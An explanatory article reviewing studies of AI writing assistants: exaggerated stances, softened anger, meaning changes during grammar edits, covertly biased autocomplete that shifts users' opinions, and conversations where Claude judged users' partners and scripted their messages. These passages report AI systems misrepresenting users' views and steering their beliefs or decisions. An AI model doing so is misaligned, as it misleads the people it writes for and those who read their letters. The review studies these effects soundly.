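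Another 10,017 people rated the paragraphs on 29 questions about the writer's political opinion, personality, emotions and background, and about the quality of the writing. Each paragraph had about ten readers, who weren't told that AI might be involved. Every writer supplied both kinds of paragraph on the same proposition, so differences between AI users and non-users can't explain the results. The main comparison leaves out the 16% of cases in which the writer preferred their own paragraph, because in real life they would presumably have sent that one.

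For questions with a scale from 0 to 100, Röttger and colleagues report the average marginal effect of AI assistance. They fitted a model that predicts a reader's rating from whether the paragraph was AI-assisted, allowing for some readers giving higher ratings than others. For each of the *n* ratings, the model predicts what the reader would give with assistance (*a*) and without it (*b*). The average marginal effect is the average difference, Σ(*a* − *b*) / *n*. An effect of +4.3 for extremity means assistance made writers seem 4.3 points more extreme on average, though some may have seemed much more extreme and others milder.

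### How readers saw the writers

AI assistance changed readers' impressions on all 29 questions. These are some of the effects on the 100-point scales:

| Readers' impression | Change with AI assistance |
|---|---|
| How informative the text is | +22.7 |
| How optimistic the writer is | +9.5 |
| How clear the text is | +9.0 |
| How confident the writer is | +7.4 |
| How friendly the writer is | +4.5 |
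| How extreme the writer's political opinion is | +4.3 |
| How open the writer is to changing their mind | −0.7 |
| How angry the writer is | −3.2 |

Few writers would mind seeming more informative. The effect on how extreme they seem is much smaller, and no official would notice a four-point difference in a single letter. But it makes both supporters and opponents seem firmer, so officials who read hundreds of assisted letters would think residents are more divided than they are.

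Readers also tended to think that writers who used AI were better educated, richer and more likely to be native English speakers. The odds that a reader would place the writer above any given level of education were 5.3 times as high with AI, so a 50% chance for an unaided writer would become 84% for an assisted one. The odds ratio was 4.4 for income and 4.1 for seeming to be a native speaker. A resident whose English is weak may welcome this, since an official might take the letter more seriously. But a city that wants to know whether poorer households oppose the plan would find it harder to recognise their letters.

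Across the 20 questions with 100-point scales, the average change in either direction was 10.2 points when the model had only a rating and 9.8 when it had bullet points. Bullet points helped surprisingly little, although they contain the writer's reasons. When the model had the writer's full paragraph, the change was 5.9 points if the researchers told it to "improve" the text and 4.5 if they told it to "rewrite" it.

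The effect on extremity was strongest with bullet points, probably because a rating of 35 shows how strongly the writer disagrees, while a list of objections doesn't, and the model treats someone with objections as firmly opposed. If so, an assistant that asks the resident for reasons should also find out how much those reasons matter to them, and its text should keep qualifiers such as the "mostly" in "mostly against".

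The researchers ran two further experiments on whether readers also treat the writers differently. They chose 400 pairs of paragraphs from the first experiment, half with the largest differences in readers' impressions and half with the smallest. In a trust game, 802 readers received 20p per paragraph and could give some of it to the author. They understood that the author would get three times that amount and could return part of it, but the researchers had fixed the returns in advance. In a persuasion experiment, 7,996 readers gave their opinion on a proposition before and after reading either a paragraph about it or a text on an unrelated topic, such as lighthouses. Röttger and colleagues refer to an "AI trust advantage" in the trust game and an "AI advantage" in the persuasion experiment, and tested whether each was larger for the pairs that differed most. An advantage in trust would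 be awkward for an official, because residents would benefit from using an assistant regardless of how well the letter represented them.

### Strength, direction and tone in newer models

Röttger and colleagues used models from 2025, but newer ones exaggerate too. *Stance Drift* (Liu, Bien and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.4, on 112 debating topics. The researchers told a model to argue for one of five positions, from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly". The same model then read the argument, without seeing its earlier instructions, and picked the position the argument seemed to express. GPT-5.4 correctly identified "agree strongly" 99.6% of the time, but "agree" only 14.7%. The main errors were moderate positions read as strong ones, neutral positions read as taking a side, and complete reversals.

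The older GPT-4.1 preserved 69% of positions overall and GPT-5.4 only 59%, so newer models aren't automatically more faithful. GPT-5.4 reached 77.5% when the researchers had it reason for longer and check its work. Liu and colleagues had people read arguments on one of the topics and found that some of these errors came from how the text was read. Anyone who argues for a moderate position will also tend to sound convinced of it, whether or not they use AI. But the errors were in the same direction as those the human readers saw in the UK experiment.

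Exaggeration makes people on both sides seem firmer. A model can also shift everyone's text towards the same side, which would make supporters of a plan seem keener and its opponents more lukewarm. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) found such a shift when nine models wrote or improved social media posts on contested topics. For example, the models moved posts towards support for gun control and opposition to atheism, despite instructions to preserve the writer's voice and meaning. The researchers measured the shift with automatic classifiers, and only in posts that stayed on the original side, since few users would publish a reversed one.

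Not all of this push is political. On the set of tweets that Tsirtsis and colleagues examined most closely, one of Google's Gemma models moved posts in favour of every topic, including both Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, except atheism. It may just have made the posts more positive, much as AI made the UK writers seem more optimistic. That would still matter on Main Street, where a more positive tone about a proposal would soften the letters of people who object to it.

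Models can also remove anger. In *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals*, Chen and Chen (2026) asked four small models to polish messages before sending and to keep their meaning. One turned "some drunk moron will start another one soon" into "it's only a matter of time before another incident occurs". Llama-3.1-8B replaced 36% of the text and kept only 42% of the signal a trained classifier could use to rank messages by hostility, while Qwen3-14B replaced 10% and kept nearly all of it. Most residents would be glad to have an insult removed from a letter to the council, but a furious resident may want the council to know how angry they are.

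### Edits that change the meaning

A resident who writes the whole letter and asks only for corrections should be safe from most of this. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, March 2026) tested that assumption with 86 student essays on self-driving cars, written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each student had revised their essay after an expert commented on it. The researchers gave the original drafts and the same comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, then compared the models' revisions with the students' own.

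The researchers measured changes in meaning with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. The students' revisions moved their essays a little, in various directions. The models' revisions moved the essays further and mostly in one direction, towards support for self-driving cars. The models also cut pronouns by 40% to 60% in general revisions, which made the essays less personal.

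One student concluded that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that perhaps America wasn't ready for self-driving cars. Claude Haiku, told to revise for grammar, reversed the comparison and wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". It kept the conclusion that America isn't ready, dropped the "perhaps", and added that the country should wait until it could enjoy the technology's advantages. A student who skimmed the new version might recognize the conclusion and miss that the argument no longer supported it.

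Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that models significantly alter meaning even when asked only to fix grammar, but their measurements for simple corrections are less alarming. When GPT-5 mini revised for grammar without the expert's comments, the essays moved by 0.051 on one embedding scale. They moved by 0.240 under the instruction the researchers call "minimal", but that instruction was "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count", which many people would take as permission to change a lot. On another scale, adding the expert's comments roughly tripled the movement from grammar edits, from 0.013 to 0.042. Those comments often concerned the argument, so the model may have been trying to follow them. A resident who asks only for spelling and grammar corrections therefore runs a fairly small risk of a changed meaning, though the reversed comparison shows that some risk remains.

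AI rewriting may also make personal reflections less concrete. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) reports that when models rewrite personal narratives, they use fewer words that mark events and causes, and add more abstraction and looking back. The pattern is similar whether the model is told to "improve" the text or only to "rewrite" it. In the nursing student's page about a hospital placement, "I stopped talking because she was crying" might become a remark about the importance of listening. The student could agree with the remark, but the teacher would no longer see what happened or how the student drew a lesson from it.

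Abdulhai and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 100 people wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness. Of the 55 who could use an AI model, 27 relied on it heavily. The share of essays that took no side was 69% higher among these heavy users than among the 45 people who had no access to AI. This seems to contradict the finding that AI makes writers look more extreme, but the heavy users may have told the model less about their views. A model argues for the writer's side when the prompt states it, but tends to discuss both sides when given only a question. A resident who types only "Write my opinion on closing Main Street" could easily get a balanced letter, while one who adds "I'm against it" could easily get a letter that overstates their opposition.

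The result about neutral essays is weaker evidence that AI misstated anyone's opinion. The researchers assigned access to AI at random, but participants chose how much to use it, and people with no firm view may have used it most. The researchers also did not ask participants what they thought about money and happiness before they wrote, so nobody can tell how many of the neutral essays misstated their writers' opinions.

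### Misstated, or better stated?

In the UK experiment, writers preferred the AI's paragraph to their own in 63% of cases. In 52% of those, or about a third of all cases, they said this was because it reflected their opinion better. They had already written their own paragraph, so they weren't choosing the AI's to save effort. Perhaps it did express their views better than they could. Someone who types 100 words about immigration for a research panel may forget their best argument or hedge out of habit, and readers would then underestimate how strongly they feel. An AI that added the argument and removed the hedge would be correcting those mistakes.

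Some of the changes do look like improvements. When Röttger and colleagues asked writers how far they would accept various effects of AI assistance, clearer writing scored 80.8 out of 100 and more informative writing 72.5. Writers were generally most accepting of the effects that turned out to be largest.

But the writers gave only 35.0 to AI making their political views seem more extreme, and it did so anyway. The researchers also compared readers' impressions of the writers with the writers' own answers to the same questions, and found that AI assistance made the impressions less accurate. This is the strongest evidence that the AI misrepresents people. If it expressed their views better than they could, readers' impressions should have been closer to the writers' own answers. The comparison is imperfect because a writer and a reader who both rate the writer's confidence at 70 may mean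 different things by that number. But this problem would affect assisted and unassisted paragraphs alike, so it wouldn't easily explain why the assisted ones gave readers a less accurate impression.

Both interpretations are probably right about different parts of the text. The AI often explains someone's reasons more fully and clearly, and they recognise those reasons as theirs. It also makes them sound surer and more extreme than they are, which is harder for them to notice. A resident could truthfully say that the letter explains their objection to moving the bus stop better than they could have, even if it also makes them sound as if they would never compromise.

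The experiment can't show how often this happens outside a study. The participants were paid to write about assigned topics, and nobody would hold them to the result. Most reported moderate knowledge of their topics and fairly high confidence in their opinions, but people who write to a city about their own street have more at stake and may edit more. They can also ask for a milder draft, whereas the participants got one draft and had to change it by hand. But the participants had just written out their own opinion and could compare the AI's version with it, which a resident who asks for a letter straight away can't do.

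The experiment also cannot distinguish a paragraph that misstated a writer's opinion from one that changed it. Writers rated their agreement before they saw the AI's paragraph, so if reading it made someone more certain, the paragraph would count as an exaggeration even though it matched what they now thought.

### Whether the user's review is enough

Most defences of writing the opinion as asked rely on the user to read the draft and correct it. In the UK experiment, writers edited only 23% of the AI's paragraphs, although they were told to edit until the text reflected their opinion. Most of the edits were small, typically changing about 4% of the text, or about five words in a 125-word paragraph. Leaving a draft alone isn't necessarily careless, since a good draft needs no editing. But readers rated the paragraphs after any edits, so the exaggeration had survived the writers' review.

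In another experiment with 669 writers, pop-up notices about AI's effects on writing did not reliably change how often people edited or which paragraph they preferred. Some writers saw a notice before editing and again before choosing a paragraph. One version warned that AI tends to make people's political opinions seem more extreme and makes them seem less open to changing their views. Another mentioned only welcome effects, such as clearer writing, and a third mentioned both. With 154 to 185 writers per notice, the experiment could have missed a small effect. The notices were also general, and didn't show writers whether their draft had the problem or which sentence to look at. A note such as "You said mostly against, and this letter sounds completely against" might work better.

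Older research on choice blindness suggests that people can miss much bigger changes. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, gave people a paper survey of moral opinions and used a magic trick to reverse two of their answers. When the participants went back over the survey, 69% missed at least one of the reversals, and many argued fluently for the opposite of what they had just said. Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, altered people's answers to political questions during a Swedish election, and participants noticed at most 22% of the changes.

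These participants had no reason to suspect that anyone had altered their answers, whereas the resident knows that the assistant wrote the letter. People may also register more than they report. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017) found that people in Argentina felt less confident about altered answers even when they hadn't noticed the change. Rachel Antell immediately noticed that a campaign site had reversed her message about the Warner Bros. merger. A user with a definite opinion will probably notice a letter that takes the wrong side, but the Swedish results suggest that a user with a weaker opinion may not.

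People can revise AI drafts thoroughly when the task demands it, but a draft of their opinion may be harder to check than a factual description. *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (2026) reports that beginners who wrote audio descriptions of videos for blind viewers changed the AI's drafts substantially, though they could still miss subtle errors or stick to its wording. A describer can replay the video to check whether a man is holding a cup. A user checking a draft of their opinion has only their own sense of how strongly they feel, which is vaguer and may shift while they read. The autocomplete users whom Bhat and colleagues interviewed felt in control but did not notice the AI's influence on their text.

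Satisfaction is also a poor guide to whether a text says what the user thinks. In the happiness experiment, heavy AI users reported less of their own voice in their essays than people who wrote unaided, but the two groups were about equally satisfied. A developer who judged an assistant by user satisfaction would count those essays as successes.

Review is therefore a reasonable safeguard against errors the user can check against a known fact, such as an invented daughter or a wrong bus route number. It is a weak safeguard against exaggeration, because each sentence can seem acceptable even when the whole letter is too strong. It is probably weakest against omissions, because the user has to remember what the letter should have contained. The resident might agree with all three sentences about the bus stop and not notice that the letter no longer mentions the compromise they would accept.

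## Does writing with an assistant change the user's mind or habits of thought?

Writing with an assistant may cause an attitude shift, a change in what the user believes afterwards. A resident's letter about Main Street would then match their view, but the assistant would have influenced what the city hears. Some researchers also suspect that people who often let an assistant write their opinions gradually get worse at forming them. The experimental evidence for attitude shifts is good, at least in the short term, but the evidence for a loss of ability is much weaker.

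### Autocomplete with a hidden bias

Research on these shifts largely began with an experiment by Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), reported in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*. They asked 1,506 people in the US to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The rest had an autocomplete tool built on OpenAI's GPT-3, which the researchers had secretly set to praise social media for one group and criticise it for the other.

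People whose tool suggested favourable views of social media were about twice as likely as unassisted writers to argue in their posts that it is good, and people whose tool suggested critical views were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad. Laziness explains only part of this effect. Participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggestion and took only 11.5% entirely from the tool. Even people who spent four to six minutes on their five sentences tended to take the position the tool suggested.

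In a survey afterwards, 45% of those who had used the favourable tool said that social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. The effect size (*d*), which is the difference between two groups' average answers divided by the standard deviation of the answers, was 0.22 for the favourable tool and 0.19 for the critical one. Both are small by the usual conventions.

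Jakesch and colleagues didn't ask for participants' opinions before the task, because people who have just stated a view may feel committed to it. As a result, they could only compare groups and couldn't see whether any individual changed their mind. The possibility that stating a view strengthens commitment to it is also a reason for an assistant to ask for the user's stance before writing.

Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2026) followed this up with two preregistered experiments on 2,582 people in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*. Dolan (2026) describes both in detail in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardized testing in education. One group had an AI tool that favoured testing and suggested phrases of about 24 words, which they could accept with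 the tab key. A second group wrote alone, and a third read a list of the AI's arguments before writing without the tool. The final survey included unrelated topics to hide the study's purpose.

On a scale from 1 to 5, people who used the tool ended up almost half a point closer to its position than people who wrote alone. The average would change by about that much if half of them moved one point, say from 3 ("not sure") to 4.

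The roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggestions shifted too. Comparing them with the unassisted writers is a little risky, because they chose to reject the suggestions and may have been different from the start. But in the social media experiment, people who disagreed with the tool accepted less of its text. If the same was true here, those who accepted nothing were probably less sympathetic to testing than average to begin with, so their earlier views are less likely to explain the shift.

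The tool also moved opinions more than the list of arguments did, so participants weren't just responding to new information. The comparison is imperfect because people read the list before they started writing but saw the tool's suggestions while writing.

In the second experiment, the researchers asked 1,097 people for their opinions weeks before each wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Some wrote with a tool whose suggestions leaned liberal or conservative depending on the topic, and their opinions moved towards the position it favoured. The opinions of people who wrote alone did not change.

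Warning some participants about the tool's bias before they wrote did not reduce the shift, and neither did telling others straight afterwards. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the team was "very surprised", because similar warnings have helped people resist misinformation. People may find it hard to correct for an influence they don't notice. According to Science News, about three-quarters of those who had AI help called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced", and most denied that the tool had affected their thinking.

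None of this shows that the participants ended up with worse opinions. Someone who opposes standardized tests may read a good argument for them and rightly reconsider. But in the social media experiment, the researchers assigned the tools at random, and the two tools shifted opinions in opposite directions, so what people came to believe depended partly on chance.

### Assistants without a deliberate bias

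The tools in these experiments pushed a view much harder than an ordinary product would. Jakesch and colleagues' tool at first tended to switch to the writer's view if the writer argued strongly for it, so they had to insert a hidden instruction before the writer's latest sentence to bring it back to its assigned view. An ordinary autocomplete tool would more likely have followed the writer, and perhaps made them surer of what they already thought. A chat assistant given only the topic of a letter has no view to follow, so any bias of its own could have more effect. The experiments therefore show the effect a biased assistant can have, but not how often everyday assistants have it.

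Some evidence suggests that even a fairly neutral assistant influences opinions. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) tested voice assistants on an issue that participants rated from −5 ("not far enough") to 5 ("too far"). Assistants set to favour a side moved opinions 0.96 points towards "not far enough" or 0.38 points towards "too far", depending on the side. An assistant that took no side still moved them 0.37 points towards "not far enough", while people who talked to no assistant hardly changed. As a share of the scale, the 0.37-point shift is about a third of the shift in the standardized-testing experiment. The model may lean towards "not far enough" by default, or people may drift that way whenever they spend time on the subject. The experiment can't separate these explanations because the comparison group had no conversation.

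*Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) found that talking to a non-directive AI "thinking partner" temporarily shifted people's priorities towards more personal values. But it also cites an experiment in which neutral five-minute chats had no effect on moral judgements, while chats with a bot designed to change those judgements changed them for two weeks.

In the long exchanges that *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) analysed, participants were most flexible early on and ultimately reaffirmed their original stance. Participants who reasoned step by step also changed the model's response 41% of the time. Someone who argues with a chatbot has to keep thinking of reasons for their own side, which may help them keep their opinion in a way that accepting suggestions doesn't.

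The clearest contrary result comes from an experiment on gun regulation. In *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Democratic Discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) recruited 1,574 people and paired each with someone who disagreed with them for an online chat. In some chats, GPT-3 offered one partner three ways to rephrase a message before sending it. One version restated the other person's point, another acknowledged that people may reasonably disagree, and the third was simply more polite. People accepted about two-thirds of the 2,742 suggestions. Opinions on gun policy moved slightly, but no more with the AI's help than without it.

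These participants had written their messages before the AI suggested anything, and its suggestions changed the tone but not the position. A resident who pastes in a draft and asks for a politer version is in much the same situation. Many Americans also have firm opinions on gun regulation, whereas Jakesch and colleagues chose social media partly because fewer people have entrenched views on it. The result is good evidence that help with wording can leave opinions unchanged, but the choice of topic may be part of the reason.

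Nobody knows how long the autocomplete shifts last, because the researchers measured only short-term effects. Some shifts from conversation do persist for a while. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) measured people's moral leanings before a conversation, after it and again later. The effect of a model that favoured following moral rules had partly faded by the last measurement, but people were still more inclined towards rules than at the start. The effect of a model that favoured the best overall outcome did not fall significantly, though with about 60 people per model, the study could easily have missed a modest decline. Argyle and colleagues found that AI rephrasing made people more willing to respect their opponents' views, but they found no sign that this had lasted when they contacted participants again nearly three months later.

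Even a brief change of opinion could matter for a consultation. If the resident sends the letter that afternoon, the city will count it even if the resident returns to their old opinion within a month.

### How a suggestion could become an opinion

One explanation is self-perception theory, which holds that people without a firm opinion infer one partly from their own behaviour, much as an observer would. A resident who has just sent three paragraphs in favour of the closure might conclude that they support it. A related explanation is cognitive dissonance, in which people notice that their writing conflicts with their opinion, find this uncomfortable and adjust the opinion. Or the suggestions may just bring certain arguments to mind, so that people think of those when surveyed, which psychologists call biased scanning. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the autocomplete experiments could not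 show which of these was at work.

Ordinary persuasion may also play a part, but it doesn't explain all the results. Jakesch and colleagues point out that if the tool's arguments had won people over, their posts should have moved towards its side gradually, but the posts leaned that way from the first sentence. People may also have deferred to the tool as an expert. Even among those who disagreed with it, only 15% said it lacked knowledge or expertise.

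Self-perception could also explain why people who accepted no suggestions shifted, because the suggestions may have influenced what they typed themselves. Bhat and colleagues found some evidence of this when they sorted the text and suggestions from the social media experiment into 20 topics, such as mental health. People who saw suggestions on a topic were more likely to write about it, even setting aside the text they had accepted. Part of this link probably runs in the other direction, because autocomplete continues what the writer has begun. For example, someone who starts a sentence about anxiety will see suggestions about mental health.

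The replayed writing sessions give a better idea of how the influence works. According to Bhat and colleagues, a suggestion first takes the writer's attention, and the writer then keeps it if they broadly agree and adapts it to their own experience. One participant described pausing to think of what to write next when a suggestion appeared: "Well, now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence." Another began to believe the suggestions because they sounded as if someone had researched the subject.

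Some participants resisted the tool's suggestions. One became suspicious after noticing how positive they were, and another rejected a point because they had no personal experience of it. But a participant who acknowledged moving away from an "original neutral stance" added, "I was fine with it." If endorsement is the test, the post expressed this person's opinion, even though they might well have stayed neutral if they had written it alone.

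If people do infer their opinions from what they send, that is another reason for the assistant to ask what they think before drafting, so that the letter contains a view they already held. Labelling a draft as the assistant's guess seems less promising, because the warnings had little effect.

None of these experiments tested a chat assistant that writes a whole letter. Such a letter might affect the resident less than autocomplete would, because they would read it after it was finished and might treat it like any other text. Or it might affect them more, because they would sign all of it.

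### A study of essay writing and the brain

Much of the public worry about lasting effects comes from one small experiment. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025), 54 students at universities around Boston wrote short essays on questions such as "Should we always think before we speak?" Each student had 20 minutes and wore an electroencephalography (EEG) cap, which records brain activity through electrodes. For the first three essays, a third of the students used ChatGPT, a third used a search engine and a third used no tools. Eighteen came back for a fourth session, in which those who had used ChatGPT wrote without tools and those who had used no tools wrote with ChatGPT. The study took four months.

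Kosmyna and colleagues measured connectivity, or how closely activity in different parts of the brain is linked. It was strongest in people who wrote without tools and weakest in ChatGPT users. When the ChatGPT users wrote without tools in the fourth session, their connectivity was higher than the no-tools group's in its first session, but lower than that group had reached by its third. They suggest that relying on AI builds up a "cognitive debt".

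The interviews after each session are closer to the resident's situation. The table shows how many of the 18 people in each group quoted nothing correctly from the essay they had just written, and how many felt the essay was fully theirs.

| Group | No correct quotation (sessions 1, 2, 3) | Full ownership (sessions 1, 2, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 18, 4, 6 | 9, 14, 12 |
| Search engine | 3, 2, 2 | 6, 14, 17 |
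| No tools | 2, 2, 2 | 16, 17, 18 |

In the first session, none of the ChatGPT users could quote their own essay. From the second session on, participants knew they would be asked to, and most of the ChatGPT users could. They had probably paid little attention to the wording the first time because they had no reason to, rather than being unable to remember it. The figures on ownership are also less clear than the usual summary of the study suggests, since more ChatGPT users than search engine users felt in the first session that the essay was fully theirs.

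Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, describe several problems with the analysis. They calculate that a study of this kind would need about 159 participants to detect a medium-sized effect reliably. The original researchers ran up to 1,000 statistical tests on the brain recordings without explaining how they chose them, and it isn't clear how consistently they corrected for running so many. They also counted the connections that were stronger in one group than in another, so a lower count does not necessarily mean less brain activity. In one frequency band, the ChatGPT group had more of these connections than the group without tools.

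The critics add that reciting a sentence is a poor measure of learning. The interviewers also asked participants to summarise their main arguments, but the paper reports no results for that question. The omission is unfortunate because that question is the closest to what a neighbour would ask the resident at a council meeting.

Kosmyna has been more cautious than many of the people who shared the study. In Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?*, Kosmyna says that the study can't show whether habitual use changes how people think, and that higher connectivity can mean either deeper engagement or less efficient thinking. Adam Green, a neuroscientist at Georgetown University, points out that the fourth session involved only 18 people, who were rewriting essays on earlier topics. Those who had used ChatGPT for three sessions wrote alone in the fourth, and their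 essays scored well with both human teachers and an AI judge, so their marks showed no sign that ChatGPT had damaged their ability to write.

### Longer-term evidence from students

Other research on students covers longer periods or measures learning more directly, though little of it concerns opinions. *Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers* (2026) describes a randomized experiment in which 117 people got help from ChatGPT, a human expert or a checklist, or got no help. The ChatGPT users wrote the best essays but showed no matching gain in knowledge. A better text therefore isn't evidence that the writer has understood more, but failing to learn something doesn't show that the writer has lost an ability either.

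The longest study, which *PAUSE* (2026) summarises, analysed 3.2 million interactions with tutoring software over ten years. After ChatGPT came out, students spent much less time on the kinds of problem that AI could solve, and they later did worse on supervised questions that tested what they remembered. AI is a likely cause because study time dropped on problems it could solve, though many other things changed for students over those ten years, including a pandemic.

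Skipping practice could affect opinions in a similar way, as Mill would have expected. The size of the effect depends on how people get their practice. A student who lets ChatGPT solve every equation hardly practises solving them, but a resident who lets it write one letter to the city will still argue about the street with neighbours and about other things at work. The risk is greater for someone who also takes those arguments to the assistant.

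### Handing over judgements in real conversations

Some people do this already. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by researchers at Anthropic, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Under its definition, a person is disempowered in a situation if they have false beliefs about it, make value judgements that aren't truly their own, or act against their values. One of its examples is very similar to the Main Street case. Someone who wants to protect a local forest from development but has little time asks an AI to draft a public comment. If the comment doesn't reflect their position, they have acted against their values, even though they know what they think and could have written a comment saying so.

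The researchers could rarely tell a user's deeper values from chat logs, so they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. An AI model rated each conversation on three measures: how far it could distort the user's beliefs, how far the user had handed over value judgements, and how far the user had handed over actions. On each measure, fewer than one conversation in a thousand was rated "severe". About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle were rated moderate or severe on at least one measure, compared with about 5% of those about society and culture and less than 1% of those about software development.

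Users who handed over value judgements typically asked questions such as "am I wrong" and accepted the answer. In some long conversations about relationships, Claude called the user's partner "toxic" or "manipulative" and said what the user should do, without asking what mattered to the user. Users who handed over actions most often wanted a complete script for what to say to a partner or relative. Claude gave them the exact words, sometimes with emojis and a time to send them, and they appear to have sent the message unchanged.

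A few users regretted sending messages that the AI had drafted, and came back to say things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". In 0.018% of conversations, or about 270 of the 1.5 million, the researchers found signs that the user had acted against their own values. The true number is probably higher, since many people with regrets wouldn't return to the same chat to mention them. The researchers found no clear case of a user adopting a value judgement that wasn't their own, but people are unlikely to report this because they would first have to notice it.

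These cases illustrate how a user's endorsement can change over time. In a separate set of rated conversations, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, and less often to those with signs that the user had acted against their values.

The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential also rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers aren't sure why. People may have grown more comfortable taking personal problems to Claude, or a different group of users may have started leaving ratings.

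The study detects delegation better than harm. A shy person who repeatedly asks for help with messages and is happy with every one might still receive a moderate rating, and Sharma and colleagues accept that deferring to someone else can be reasonable. They also looked at each conversation separately, so they can't tell whether anyone became more dependent over time.

### Whether people could lose the ability to form opinions

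None of these studies tested whether people who let an assistant write their opinions become worse at forming them. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people either to use an assistant for all such writing for several months or to do it themselves. Everyone would then give an opinion, with reasons and without an assistant, on an unfamiliar local issue, such as a plan to remove a bus stop. The researchers could then change one of the facts, for example by announcing that the stop would stay, and see whether people reconsidered in a way that fitted their reasons.

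Comparing the quality of people's letters would not be enough, because someone who has forgotten how to write to a council but can still explain what they want has lost something fairly minor. Sharma and colleagues make the same point about people who can no longer navigate by the stars because they have GPS. They think losing a skill is disempowering only if people need it to see their situation accurately, judge what matters to them or act on it. Working out one's own opinion is surely such a skill.

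If there is a danger, people may be able to avoid much of it by thinking before they turn to the assistant. In the fourth session of the essay experiment, people who switched to ChatGPT after writing alone had higher brain connectivity than the regular ChatGPT users had shown, and asked it for information more often. In the experiment on money and happiness by Abdulhai and colleagues, people who used AI only for information or advice felt their essays were in their own voice as much as people without AI did. Both comparisons are confounded, because the people who switched to ChatGPT were returning to familiar topics, and those who used AI only for information or advice had chosen to use it that way.

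## Do people's opinions become more alike?

If an assistant makes each resident's opinion sound slightly more like everyone else's in their letters to the city, no resident will see much wrong with their own letter, but the city could get a poorer idea of what residents as a whole think. Researchers have repeatedly found homogenization, a fall in the variety of texts or opinions across many people, in AI-assisted writing. Most of their evidence concerns wording and ideas, though, and very little concerns what people believe.

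People's style, reasons, expressed stance and private beliefs can all become more alike, but not necessarily together. Supporters who sign a campaign's form letter express the same stance and reasons in the same style, but may privately disagree with much of it. Two columnists at one newspaper may write in the same house style and disagree on most issues. Private belief, meaning what a resident would say about the closure to someone they trusted, with no letter in front of them, is the hardest of the four to measure.

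### Five letters about Main Street

Suppose five residents rate the closure from 0 (strongly against) to 100 (strongly in favour), and the same assistant then writes a letter for each.

| Resident | Own stance | Letter's stance | Own main reason | Letter's main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop owner | 10 | 20 | Deliveries | Deliveries |
| Bus passenger | 30 | 35 | The number 14 stop | Air quality |
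| Student | 50 | 50 | Café tables outside | Air quality |
| Parent | 70 | 65 | A safer walk to school | A safer walk to school |
| Cyclist | 90 | 80 | Room for bikes | Air quality |

Each of them could reasonably send their letter. The shop owner still opposes the plan, the cyclist still supports it, and no letter is more than ten points from its sender's opinion. The bus passenger may well agree that diverted traffic would worsen the air on the next street. The average stance is still 50, so city officials who looked only at the average would not see any change.

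The standard deviation measures how far stances typically lie from the average. It is √(Σ(*x* − *m*)² / *n*), where *x* is each person's stance, *m* is the average and *n* is the number of people. In this example it falls by a quarter, from 28.3 to 21.2.

Reasons are categories, so their variety needs a different measure, entropy. It is −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is the share of letters that give each reason. If five letters each give a different reason, the entropy is 2.32 bits. If three of them cite air quality and the other two each give a different reason, it is 1.37 bits. If all five give the same reason, it is zero.

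For whole texts, researchers often use mean pairwise similarity. A program turns each letter into an embedding, compares every pair of letters (ten pairs for five letters) and averages the results. The usual comparison is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, *A*·*B* / (‖*A*‖ ‖*B*‖), which is 1 when they point in the same direction. The method is convenient because nobody has to read the letters. But a letter that opposes the closure because of air quality may score as very similar to one that supports it for the same reason, so a rise in text similarity is weak evidence that stances have converged.

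### Style

The evidence is best for writing style. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025; published in Nature Human Behaviour in August 2026) analysed more than 880,000 texts. The study measured how much texts differed in complexity each month, starting in 2018, in Reddit stories, local news articles and abstracts of computer science papers. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, this variation began to fall or fell faster in all three. In the abstracts, where it was already falling, it fell nearly three times as fast.

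The researchers also tested whether the share of AI-written texts in earlier months helped predict later changes in variety. It did for the abstracts and the Reddit stories, but not for the news articles, perhaps because editors were already imposing a common style. The Reddit result is less certain than the one for abstracts because it uses a lag of 20 months in a series of only 83 months. Many other things also changed online in those years and could have affected variety.

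Sourati and colleagues therefore ran a more direct test, in which three models (GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro) polished texts that people had written before ChatGPT. The variance in complexity fell by 21% to 50%, depending on the model and the kind of text. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so the standard deviation, which was the measure used for the five residents, fell by about 11% to 29%.

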